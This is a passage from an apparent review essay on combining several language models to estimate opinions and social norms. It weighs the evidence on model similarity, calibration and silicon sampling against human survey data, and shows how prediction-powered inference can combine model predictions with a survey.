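As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ, so no number of such models is worth more than about two independent ones. The formula can also be written as $\rho\sigma^2+(1-\rho)\sigma^2/n$, and averaging shrinks only the second term, which is specific to each model, not the first, which the models share. A judge who asks four models what a word ordinarily means should therefore not treat matching answers as four separate confirmations.

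The calculation assumes that the models are equally accurate and that any models added later would make errors as similar as those of these four. Only the average correlation matters when models are equally accurate, so the pairs don't all have to be equally similar. The calculation also leaves out any error that is the same for every scenario. If all four models rated every behaviour half a point too high, the correlations wouldn't change and averaging wouldn't remove the error. Some of the measured correlation comes from sampling error in the survey. Allowing for this would lower the average correlation to roughly 0.43 and raise the limit from 2.0 to about 2.3.

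Pooling reduces some of the largest errors in the study much more than others. GPT-4.5 underestimated how appropriate it is to wave to a friend in one's own room by 4.70 points on the 0–9 scale, but the other three models were close, so the average of the four is only 0.69 points too low. All four overestimated how appropriate it is to kiss at the movies, so their average is still 2.38 points too high. For mumbling at the movies, the average is 2.63 points too low, hardly better than GPT-4.5 alone.

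The four models weren't equally accurate, so averaging them could do worse than using the best one alone. GPT-4.5's average error was 0.68 points. If the models' typical errors are in proportion to their average errors, the average of all four should have an error of about 0.61. That is 10% lower than GPT-4.5's, a smaller gain than the table's 21%, which compares the pool with a typical member. Averaging GPT-4.5 with only Claude Sonnet 4 would leave the error at about 0.68, because Claude's larger errors would offset the benefit of averaging.

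Choosing models only for their differences wouldn't work well either. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 made the least similar errors (a correlation of 0.29), but they were also the two least accurate models. By the same rough calculation, averaging the two would give an error of 0.67, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were the most alike.

### Learning which models to trust

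A plain average gives every model the same weight. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested whether a computer could learn better weights from past questions. The task was forecasting, where the right answer eventually becomes known. Fifteen models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, estimated the probability of statements from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. The main test used 94 statements that were settled after every model's training data ended.

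Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement came true, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The plain average of the 15 models scored 0.313 and the median 0.343. Weighting the models by logistic regression reduced the score to 0.241, and a small neural network reached 0.264. Both learned methods beat every individual model.

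Answering 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25, which is better than the plain average and only slightly worse than the best learned method. The models were often confident and wrong, so a method that makes their forecasts more cautious will improve the score even if it learns nothing about which model to trust. Douven found that a formula using only two models, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.243. This formula can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%, which probably explains some of its success.

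Caution explains only part of the gain from the learned weights. Given one statement that came true and one that didn't, the learned weights gave the true one a higher probability 63.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the plain average, which is no better than chance. Making every forecast more cautious by the same amount wouldn't change which statement ranked higher, so the weights must have extracted some real information.

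They tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the others' (a correlation of 0.48) and had almost no relation to the models' own accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, the first correlation is suggestive at best, but it fits the variance formula, in which a pool benefits from members that make different mistakes.

Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher probability from any of them lowered the combined forecast. Negative weights can correct an error that models share. Suppose one model always overestimates a rating by 1 point and another by 2. Their average is 1.5 points too high, but doubling the first estimate and subtracting the second gives the correct rating.

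Applying this method to social norms would require a set of norms that a good survey had already measured. The weights might then improve estimates for similar norms that nobody had surveyed. The researchers would also have to check that the models hadn't seen the survey's results in training. Many of the 208 questions in Douven's full set were settled before some models' training data ended. On that set, the average of the small open models had an error score 36% higher than that of the commercial models. On the 94 later questions, it was 9% higher.

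People who pooled their knowledge still did much better. On the 208 questions, the models' plain average scored 0.266, while Manifold's prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132. An earlier 31-question study cited by Douven found that the median of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from the forecasts of 925 people. Those people forecast separately, whereas Manifold's traders could respond to one another and had reason to bet on subjects they knew about.

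### How many views a group of models covers

To build a list of views, a pool keeps every view that any model expresses rather than averaging them, because averaging would remove the differences that the list should contain. This serves the aim that Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used participants' ratings of how well each reply represented them to calculate how much of the range of views eight models cover. Across 60 contested questions, each model alone covered between 35% and 41% of the views. The eight models together covered 69%, counting a view as covered if any of their replies represented it. Weighting each view by the number of people who hold it raised coverage to between 43% and 53% for single models and 77% for the eight together.

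This is the best evidence that pooling lengthens the list of views, but the gain is smaller than eight unrelated models would produce. If each model covered a random 39% of the views, the chance that all eight missed a particular view would be 0.61⁸, or 2%, and the pool would cover 98%. The actual pool covered 69%. Some views are probably harder to cover than others, so 98% is not a realistic expectation, but the gap shows that the models often leave out the same views.

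The combined figure may also be somewhat too high. Each question had only about 60 participants, so the result for a view held by 5% of them depends on about three people's ratings. The average of three ratings can reach the required 4 out of 5 by chance, and this is more likely to happen at least once across eight replies. The figure also assumes that someone reads all eight replies. Participants did not rate a merged version, which might treat each view too briefly for its holders to feel represented.

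A longer list can also include more views that nobody holds, which lowers its validity in Wu and Bodhwani's sense. Suppose people hold six views on phone calls on trains. Two models each list three real views and one invented one, and two of the real views appear on both lists.

| List | Real views | Invented views | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model alone | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
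| Everything either model lists | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Only what both models list | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Keeping only the views that both models list removes the invented ones, but it also removes half of the real ones. This method works only if the models invent different views. If both had learned the same stereotype about train passengers, it would be kept. Models can therefore suggest views to look for, but researchers have to ask people to find out whether anyone holds them.

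### The dispute over how alike models are

Pooling models adds less when their answers are already similar. The best-known study of this similarity, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. It compared the answers using software that represents whole texts as lists of numbers, much as word embeddings do for single words. Two texts get a similarity score of 1 if their lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

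Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real variety when the models share training data and alignment methods. When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers plotted answers to a request for a metaphor about time, they saw two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

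Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores mean little without a suitable comparison. The original comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of this kind, such as metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity between 0.70 and 0.72. This is about the same as the lowest averages Jiang and colleagues reported for different models.

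Some concentration remains after a fairer comparison, so the critique doesn't show that models are varied. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of the original study's pairs. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, some of which made several comparisons, 80.5% mentioned a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. There were 33 other comparisons, including a glacier and a candle, most of them rare. Of 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% involved weaving. The pattern is one dominant answer with many rare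 ones, rather than two large groups.

Because the models gave many rare metaphors rather than only two, someone collecting views can expect more requests to turn up new ones, though slowly. Most of the rare metaphors, however, came from answers that offered several at once, which five of the 15 models often wrote. Of the 37 metaphors, 26 never appeared in an answer that gave just one, and 85% of those single-metaphor answers used the river. This suggests that asking one model for ten possibilities may reveal more than asking ten models for one each, although the study didn't compare these directly.

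Rewording the prompt to ask for an unusual metaphor also helped somewhat. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

Neither study compared the models with people. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus. If most people would also choose it, the models' preference might accurately reflect human taste.

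Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They used 390 requests in 13 languages, each with about three answers written by different volunteers, and collected 50 answers to each from 23 open models. Higher numbers mean more similar answers.

| Pair of answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
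| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Switching to another model adds more variety than asking the same model again. Taken at face value, using a different model for every answer closes just over half of the gap in variety between one model and different people. Models resembled one another more than people did in all of the 13 languages except Basque.

The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, and length could affect the scores. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and found that the gap between one model asked repeatedly and different people barely changed. They also confirmed that gap with other software and with a count of shared letter sequences. They compared different models with only one measure, so the 0.750 is less certain. It may also overstate the useful variety, because some of the smallest models wrote incoherent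 answers in languages other than English, and these don't resemble any other answers.

Similarity scores don't show which human answers the models miss. To find these, Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, counted a human answer as covered when at least one model answer was within a set distance of it. They tested five open models on two creativity tasks, such as thinking of uses for a rope, and on Harry Potter fan fiction. As a baseline, they also measured how well one group of human answers covered another of the same size.

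The second human group covered about 89% of the first group's answers on all three tasks. A single model covered 50% to 55% on average at the more varied of two settings. Each model the researchers then added to the pool covered fewer new human answers than the one before. The full pool still covered less than the second human group, even though it contained more answers.

The models did worst at covering unusual answers, those least like what other people wrote. In the fan fiction, they more often missed passages that brought in characters from outside the Harry Potter books or used fragmentary prose. Human groups also covered unusual answers less well than typical ones, but the models fell further behind them on the unusual ones. A pool of models may therefore cover the common views well but still miss many of the rare ones, which are the hardest for a researcher to think of alone.

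These studies tested small or older models, mostly on creative requests. Originality matters more in fiction than in an answer about phone calls on trains, so the numbers may not carry over to questions about norms. The direction of the results probably does, because leading models also give more similar moral reasons than people do, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues found substantial gaps on political and personal questions.

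### A panel of models on moral dilemmas

Russo and colleagues' study of Reddit dilemmas directly tests whether pooling brings models' proportions of verdicts closer to people's. The researchers compared single models with a panel of ten models from six families, including GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen. Each model on the panel gave a verdict on each dilemma, and they then drew models at random until they had as many verdicts as people had given. The score was again the gap between people's and models' shares of "acceptable" verdicts.

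The panel's average gap was 0.22, compared with 0.25 for OpenAI's models, which were the best single models, and 0.28 for the Claude models. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap was about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for OpenAI's models.

This could mean that the panel represented more of the views people hold. But averaging would reduce the gap even if it didn't. Let *P* be the share of people who say "acceptable" and $Q_i$ the share of model *i*'s verdicts that do. Then

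$$\left|P-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i Q_i\right|\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left|P-Q_i\right|$$

The left side is the panel's gap, apart from chance in the random draws, and the right side is its members' average gap. The panel's gap can therefore never be larger than that average, and it is smaller whenever some models' shares are above the human share and others are below it.

Suppose 60% of people find a behaviour acceptable. One model always says it is acceptable and another always says it isn't, so their gaps from the human figure are 0.40 and 0.60. Pooling them equally gives 50%, which reduces the gap to 0.10. Yet neither model's answers showed that people were divided, and the second model might have misread the dilemma. If both models had always said "acceptable", the pool's gap would have been 0.40.

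The formula does not guarantee that a pool will beat its best member, so beating OpenAI's models by 0.03 is a real result, though a small one. Russo and colleagues report that the dilemmas were spread almost evenly over levels of agreement from 50% to 100%, so average agreement was about 75%. Answering 50/50 to every dilemma without reading it would therefore have given a gap of about 0.25, which is as good as the best single models.

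A slightly better guesser could match the panel. Suppose someone picks the side they think the majority takes and always predicts that 75% of people are on it. When the pick is right, the average gap is about 0.125, and when it is wrong, about 0.50. Being right on three dilemmas out of four gives

$$0.75\times 0.125+0.25\times 0.50\approx 0.22$$

This guesser uses no information about which dilemmas divide people, so the panel's score doesn't require that information either. Most or all of the panel's advantage over single models could come from making extreme answers more moderate. In Jo's experiment with survey questions, flattening one model's probabilities by a fixed amount achieved about half the improvement that training on survey data did, which is consistent with this explanation.

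The panel's results on the hardest dilemmas suggest that its ten models didn't differ much in their judgments. People split almost evenly on these dilemmas, so a gap of 0.30 means that the panel gave one verdict about 80% of the time. If all ten models lean the same way, asking them more times won't produce an even split.

Two further comparisons would show whether a panel contributes anything besides caution. The first would compare the panel with a single model whose answers the researchers had moved a fixed distance towards 50%. If that model did as well, the panel's variety would be unnecessary. The second would compare how much the panel's members disagree on dilemmas that divide people with how much they disagree on those that don't. If they disagreed more on the divisive dilemmas, their disagreement would be a useful warning that the public is divided, even though the shares themselves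 were wrong.

### Giving the answers population weights

If language models don't weight views by how many people hold them, researchers can try to add those weights. In 2024 Shangbin Feng and colleagues introduced Modular Pluralism, which uses several models, each trained on text from a different broad community. Each model predicts how opinion divides, and the method averages the predictions equally. This brings in perspectives that one model might lack, but an equal average matches the population only if the communities are the same size or the errors from weighting them equally happen to cancel out.

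*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses population statistics instead. For a given survey question and country, a model chooses which traits are relevant in addition to age and gender, such as religion or education. The method then forms every combination of these traits and calculates each combination's share of the population by multiplying the shares of the individual traits. If 20% of a country's people are over 65 and 40% have a degree, the estimate for people over 65 with a degree is 8%. The true figure could be much lower, because older people in many countries had less access to universities.

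After removing implausible combinations, the method has a model write several different perspectives for each group. The same model or another one predicts how a person with each perspective would answer. The method averages these predictions within each group and then across groups. Since a single model writes all the perspectives, this is more a way to get varied answers from one model and combine them than a pool of different models.

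Wu and colleagues tested the method on 28,763 country-question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. They compared three ways of combining the groups: weighting them by population, weighting them equally, and giving smaller groups more weight. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey results, where lower is better. It omits the third way, which scored almost the same as equal weighting.

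| Model that predicted the answers | Asked directly about the country | Modular Pluralism | Groups weighted by population | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

Both versions of Demographic Pluralism came closer to the surveys than Modular Pluralism did. Softening extreme answers probably explains part of this, as it may for the panel of models, but there is evidence that it doesn't explain everything. On questions where most people in a country agreed, Demographic Pluralism's predictions stayed about as concentrated as those of the other methods, so it wasn't simply spreading out its answers on every question. Using varied perspectives without linking them to demographic groups also generally gave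 worse results.

Variation within groups was especially important. In a test with Qwen2.5 7B, writing only one perspective for each group raised the distance from 0.21 to 0.31. A method that treats all older religious women in a country as having one opinion loses much of the disagreement it is meant to measure.

Surprisingly, equal weights did slightly better than population weights, which are correct if the estimate for each group is accurate. Wu and colleagues found that the estimates tended to be worse for larger groups, so population weights gave more influence to larger errors. For example, if 80% of people belong to a group in which 70% support a policy, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 30% do, true support is 62%. If a model estimates the smaller group correctly but puts the larger one at 95%, population weights give 82% and equal weights give 62.5%. Equal weights are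 nearly right here only because giving the larger group too little weight offsets the overestimate of its support.

Equal weighting also makes the result depend on how the researcher draws the groups. Splitting one religious group into two denominations doubles its influence, although no one's opinion has changed. Wu and colleagues therefore don't recommend equal weighting as a general rule. The weighting schemes differ by at most 0.008 in the table, which is much smaller than the remaining distance between each prediction and the surveys.

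Weights can instead come from survey answers. Prompts to Proxies, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, has a model answer as a fixed set of invented people, then fits a weight for each person so that the combined answers reproduce a country's survey results. The weights can then be applied to new questions, but only in countries with suitable surveys. On questions not used to fit the weights, the average distance was 0.29 to 0.36, depending on the model, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for Demographic Pluralism with equal weights. Weights that reproduce a country's past answers evidently don't always work for new questions, so researchers still need some fresh survey data to check the results.

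## Model answers as evidence in social research

Good surveys are expensive, and getting people to answer them has become harder. Some researchers therefore hope to replace respondents with a language model, or at least to interview fewer people. But they cannot tell how wrong the model's answers are without asking some people the same questions.

### The first silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling to get around a problem with training text, which is that people who write on the internet don't resemble the public. They didn't ask OpenAI's GPT-3 how Americans vote. They took the traits of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and turned each set into a first-person backstory that included age, race, ideology and party. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016,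 I voted for". With V for the vote and B for the backstory, the estimate is

$$P(V) = \sum_B P_{\text{model}}(V \mid B)\,P_{\text{survey}}(B)$$

The mix of people comes from the survey, and the model only predicts how each kind of person votes. This corrects for groups that write more or less than their share of the population, but not for the model's mistakes about what a group thinks.

| Election | Republican share, survey respondents | Republican share, GPT-3 | Individual votes that matched |
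|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

The match for individuals is high, but the backstories included the respondent's party. GPT-3 was right for 97% of strong partisans but only 53% to 62% of independents, where guessing would be right about half the time. Between 2016 and 2020, the Republican share fell by 6.5 points among respondents but rose by 4 points in GPT-3's answers. This could be because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019 or because the 2020 backstories lacked two details that the earlier ones had.

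Argyle and colleagues spent $29 having GPT-3 list four words to describe each party's supporters. Human judges thought that people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the lists people actually wrote. The researchers concluded that silicon samples, or simulated respondents, could help others explore hypotheses about US politics before paying for human respondents.

In an early critique published in 2024, political scientists used the same election survey to test whether silicon samples show how people's traits relate to their opinions. They had ChatGPT take on the traits of 7,530 respondents and rate feelings towards various groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The overall averages were fairly close to people's, but 48% of the relationships between ratings and traits such as age, income and party differed significantly from those in the human data. Of these, 32% had the opposite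 sign, which is about 15% of all the relationships.

### The best results on each side

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, and the participants also filled in surveys. The model then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family and politics.

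| Basis of the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic details, which most silicon samples use, were only about one point better than guessing the most common answer. Interviews and surveys helped much more, and together they removed about half of the typical statistical distortion, such as too little variety in the answers. They didn't improve predictions of what people did in economic games with real money. The method could let researchers ask participants fewer questions, but it can't replace participants, because it begins by interviewing them at length.

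Models have also done well at predicting the results of experiments. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. But a correlation can be high even when the predicted effects are too large, and Park and colleagues list inflated effects among the known faults of simulations.

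A simple statistical method can do as well as a language model at simulating survey respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) scored simulated respondents on how well they preserved the structure of a psychological survey, including how answers to different questions are related. The best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a formula that reproduces how often people give each answer and how pairs of answers are related, scored 0.82 after the researchers fitted it to other respondents' answers. Real answers from the people being simulated scored 0.89.

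The copula needs human data, so a researcher who has none might still prefer a language model, but couldn't tell how far to trust it. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave models some of a Taiwanese respondent's answers and had them predict others. Accuracy varied by topic, from 67% for partisan attitudes to 23% for views on sovereignty.

### Answers that depend on how researchers ask

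Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models. All the models favoured some answers because of their position or label, such as the letter A. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders to remove this bias, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question. This included whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people say no.

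A model that answers survey questions at random will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided, although it has learned nothing about any group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained much of the apparent similarity between models and particular groups in earlier studies.

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and the order of the options matters less for some newer ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small effects, but GPT-5 mini's answers to yes/no questions shifted by 23 points towards the option listed last. Randomising the order is an easy precaution.

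Small changes in wording can reverse a model's answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a popular online test with 62 propositions and no neutral option. The question introducing each proposition was reworded in ten ways, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 propositions and a small Mistral model on 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". A study of social norms that used only one wording would have reported one of these answers as the model's position.

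Those models had to choose a side. Without an instruction to pick an option, three of the four GPT models tested never gave a valid answer, and most of the invalid answers the researchers examined argued both sides. Forcing a choice therefore changes what a study measures. It may be reasonable for finding out which way a model leans, but it provides little evidence of what users will read.

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell compared the effect of question format on models' answers with the differences between countries in people's answers. They gave five models 180 opinion questions, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of human answers across 15 countries was 0.114. The format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that, so the country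 a model appears to resemble could depend on the question's format.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The model showed such preferences when it had to choose between countries on a four-point scale, but when they added a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint every time. The unequal ranking may still matter if a user forces the same choice, but it isn't evidence that the model would express such a preference unprompted.

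Question format affects people's answers too, which is why pollsters test their questionnaires. But a model's biases needn't resemble people's, so precautions designed for human respondents may not be enough.

### Respondents who are too alike

Simulated respondents can match the human totals on every question and still not resemble real people. Suppose half of a population is religious and goes to church, and the other half does neither. A simulation that draws each person's two answers independently gets both totals right, but half of its respondents are either religious people who never go to church or churchgoers who aren't religious.

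Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure this problem by treating a person's answers to 100 questions as a point. For each real respondent, they find the distance to the nearest simulated one. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which captures the people whom the simulation represents badly, and divide it by the same figure for distances between real respondents:

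$$\text{coverage gap} = \frac{d^{95}_{\text{human}\to\text{simulated}}}{d^{95}_{\text{human}\to\text{human}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the simulation represents people as well as another human sample would. On questions from the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer separately from the human totals scored 1.16, and a Gaussian copula scored 1.04. These two methods had the advantage of using answers from the people they were trying to match. The language models were also mostly small, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Larger models and more reasoning sometimes improved on the separate draws, but nothing the researchers tried beat the copula.

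Some models made the groups they were imitating look more uniform than they are. Llama 3.3 70B's simulated respondents were unusually close to some real person, at 0.72 on the reverse measure, but its coverage gap was 1.28. Its simulated women in their thirties, for instance, would tend to resemble a typical woman of that age, leaving less typical women unrepresented.

Errors also tend to be larger for small groups. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a test by the pollster G. Elliott Morris and the survey company Verasight, in which the average error was about 8 points for the main demographic groups. The error reached 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump and 30 for Pacific Islanders. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, and estimates from such surveys are also imprecise for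 small groups.

Simulated answers that vary too little can lead researchers to survey too few people. The 2024 critique calculated how many partisans a survey would need to detect that Americans' preference for their own party had grown since 2012. The change was 12.5 points in ChatGPT's answers, with a standard deviation of 16.1, and 7.8 points in human answers, with a standard deviation of 31.4. For a 99% chance of detecting the change, a survey would need 33 people based on ChatGPT's figures, but about 300 based on the human ones. A researcher who relied on the simulation and interviewed 33 people would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the real change.

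Alignment training can narrow a model's answers, but Ku found too little variety in conventional statistical models as well. If 60% of women in their thirties accept something, the best guess about any one of them is that she accepts it, so a method that makes the best guess for each person will predict that all of them do. Improving accuracy about individuals can therefore make the variety of answers less realistic, and vice versa.

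### Memorised results and changing models

A model's answers may match a survey because its training data included the results. This is a problem when researchers want to know whether the method will work on a new question, as they usually do, rather than just look up old findings.

Several studies have tried to rule out the possibility that models answer accurately because their training data included the surveys or their findings. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models could recite at most 4.7% of their survey's questions word for word, and that reciting more wasn't associated with better scores. A model could still have been trained on text about the findings without memorising the questions. Hewitt and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they found that GPT-4's predictions remained accurate for unpublished experiments.

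*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used unpublished data from a 2010 experiment on how Koreans buy instant noodles. The models were reasonably good at reproducing how purchases changed between conditions. But for the number of packets people bought, no model matched the human distribution more closely than a baseline that used the overall distribution for every condition. Because the data were unpublished, memorisation can't explain all of the models' success, but accuracy on a famous survey is still weaker evidence than accuracy on data that no model could have seen.

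Even a sound result may be impossible to repeat. The 2024 critique compared ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to April's, but by July the coldest ratings had become warmer and the warmest slightly cooler. OpenAI had updated the model on 25 June and promised to keep the old version available only until September. Anyone who repeated the study later and got a different answer couldn't tell whether the original researchers had made a mistake or the model had changed. Researchers can avoid this by saving a copy of an open model, though running a large one takes expensive hardware.

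### Calibrating a model on human answers

If a model makes the same kind of error on many questions, a few human answers may be enough to correct it. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys.

Suppose a model predicts that 60%, 20%, 20% and 0% of people will choose the four answers to a question about trust in doctors, and the human shares are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. The researchers pair each predicted share with the matching human share (60 with 25, 20 with 50, and so on) and fit a regression to many such pairs. For a new question, they apply the regression to each of the model's shares and rescale the results to add up to 100%. If the regression gives 30, 70, 10 and 10, which add up to 120, the final shares are 25%, 58%, 8% and 8%.

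Calibration improved the match in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model and method, with an average gain of 16.3 points out of 100. One to ten human distributions could be enough for calibration. The gains were largest where the original answers were worst. For the most powerful model in each of five families, calibration raised the average score from 64 to 85 when the researchers sampled answers, and from 80 to 85 when they asked for percentages directly. Adding demographic details to the prompt made no consistent difference.

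Much of this improvement may have little to do with the models' answers. Of the 15 calibrated scores for these five models on the World Values Survey without demographic details, nine scores from four different models were exactly 80.3. This would happen if the regression predicted the same shares every time, such as an even split, regardless of the model's answers. Calibration improved results for some demographic groups and worsened them for others, so a researcher studying a particular group needs human answers from that group.

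### Combining a human sample with model predictions

Unlike calibration, prediction-powered inference guarantees that the corrected answer to a new question is right on average, but it requires asking a random sample of people that question. It builds on methods that survey researchers have used for decades.

The researcher needs a survey of *n* people and a much larger file, such as census records, that describes *N* people but doesn't include their answers. A model predicts an answer for everyone in both. The estimate of the population's average is the average prediction in the large file plus the average difference between people's answers and the model's predictions in the survey:

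$$\hat{\mu} = \overline{f(X)}_{\text{file}} + \overline{\left(Y - f(X)\right)}_{\text{survey}}$$

Here $X$ is what the researcher knows about a person, $f(X)$ is the model's prediction and $Y$ is the person's answer. A bar means the average over everyone in the file or in the survey. If both groups represent the same population, the model's average cancels out, whatever it is, and the expected value is $E[f(X)] + E[Y] - E[f(X)] = E[Y]$.

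Suppose that half of a country's people are under 45, and that 80% of the younger half accept phone calls on trains, while 40% of the older half do. Across the whole country, 60% accept the calls. A random sample of 1,000 people happens to include 520 younger and 480 older people. If each group in the sample accepts the calls at exactly the same rate as in the country, the sample's figure is 60.8%.

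A model predicts 95% acceptance for younger people and 55% for older people, which is 15 points too high for both. Its average prediction is 75% in the census file and 75.8% in the sample. The combined estimate is 75 + (60.8 − 75.8), or 60%. The model is badly biased, but it correctly predicts that younger people are more accepting, so the difference between its two averages shows that the sample contains slightly too many people who accept calls.

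Now suppose that another model gets the age difference backwards and predicts 55% for younger people and 95% for older ones.

| Predictions for younger and older people | Model alone | Combined estimate | Standard error (points) | Number of interviews it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 60.8% | 1.55 | 1,000 |
| 95% and 55% | 75% | 60.0% | 1.41 | 1,200 |
| 55% and 95% | 75% | 61.6% | 1.90 | 667 |

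The standard errors come from the variance of the estimate,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f(X))}{n}$$

in which the first term is negligible when the file is very large. With the backwards model, the estimate would still average 60% over many random samples, but any one estimate would probably be further off. A bad model therefore costs precision, not validity. Being 15 points too high for everyone costs nothing at all. Researchers can limit the damage by multiplying all the predictions by a number between 0 and 1, since multiplying by 0 leaves only the human average.

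The guarantee depends on the human sample. If people who dislike phone calls are also less willing to answer surveys, the correction will be wrong in the same direction as the survey. A pollster could also have corrected for age in this example with ordinary weighting, so a language model is worth using only if it predicts differences that simpler methods miss.

So far, the measured gains are small. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two large US surveys, with about 3 million census records for each. For estimating averages, using the best language models was equivalent to interviewing 2.6% to 2.8% more people. That is about 100 extra people for the General Social Survey, which had 3,544 respondents. Using conventional statistical models trained on earlier surveys was equivalent to interviewing 7.5% to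 12.2% more people.

These figures are low because demographic details predict opinions poorly. If the predictions explain a share *R*² of the variation in people's answers, combining them with a survey of *n* people gives about the same precision as surveying *n*/(1 − *R*²) people. Explaining 10% of the variation is therefore equivalent to surveying only 11% more people. Language models may be more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5 mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers.

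### What different uses require

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers should test simulated respondents according to their intended use. This makes sense because a mistake does much more harm in some uses than in others.

Generating hypotheses requires the least evidence that models reflect people's views, since the hypotheses will be tested with people later. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, found that many models associate a Dutch street slang with people from migrant backgrounds, as did the 83 people they tested. Researchers could use models to look for similar associations with an unstudied slang, then check them with speakers and non-speakers. The main risk is that researchers will overlook hypotheses that models never suggest.

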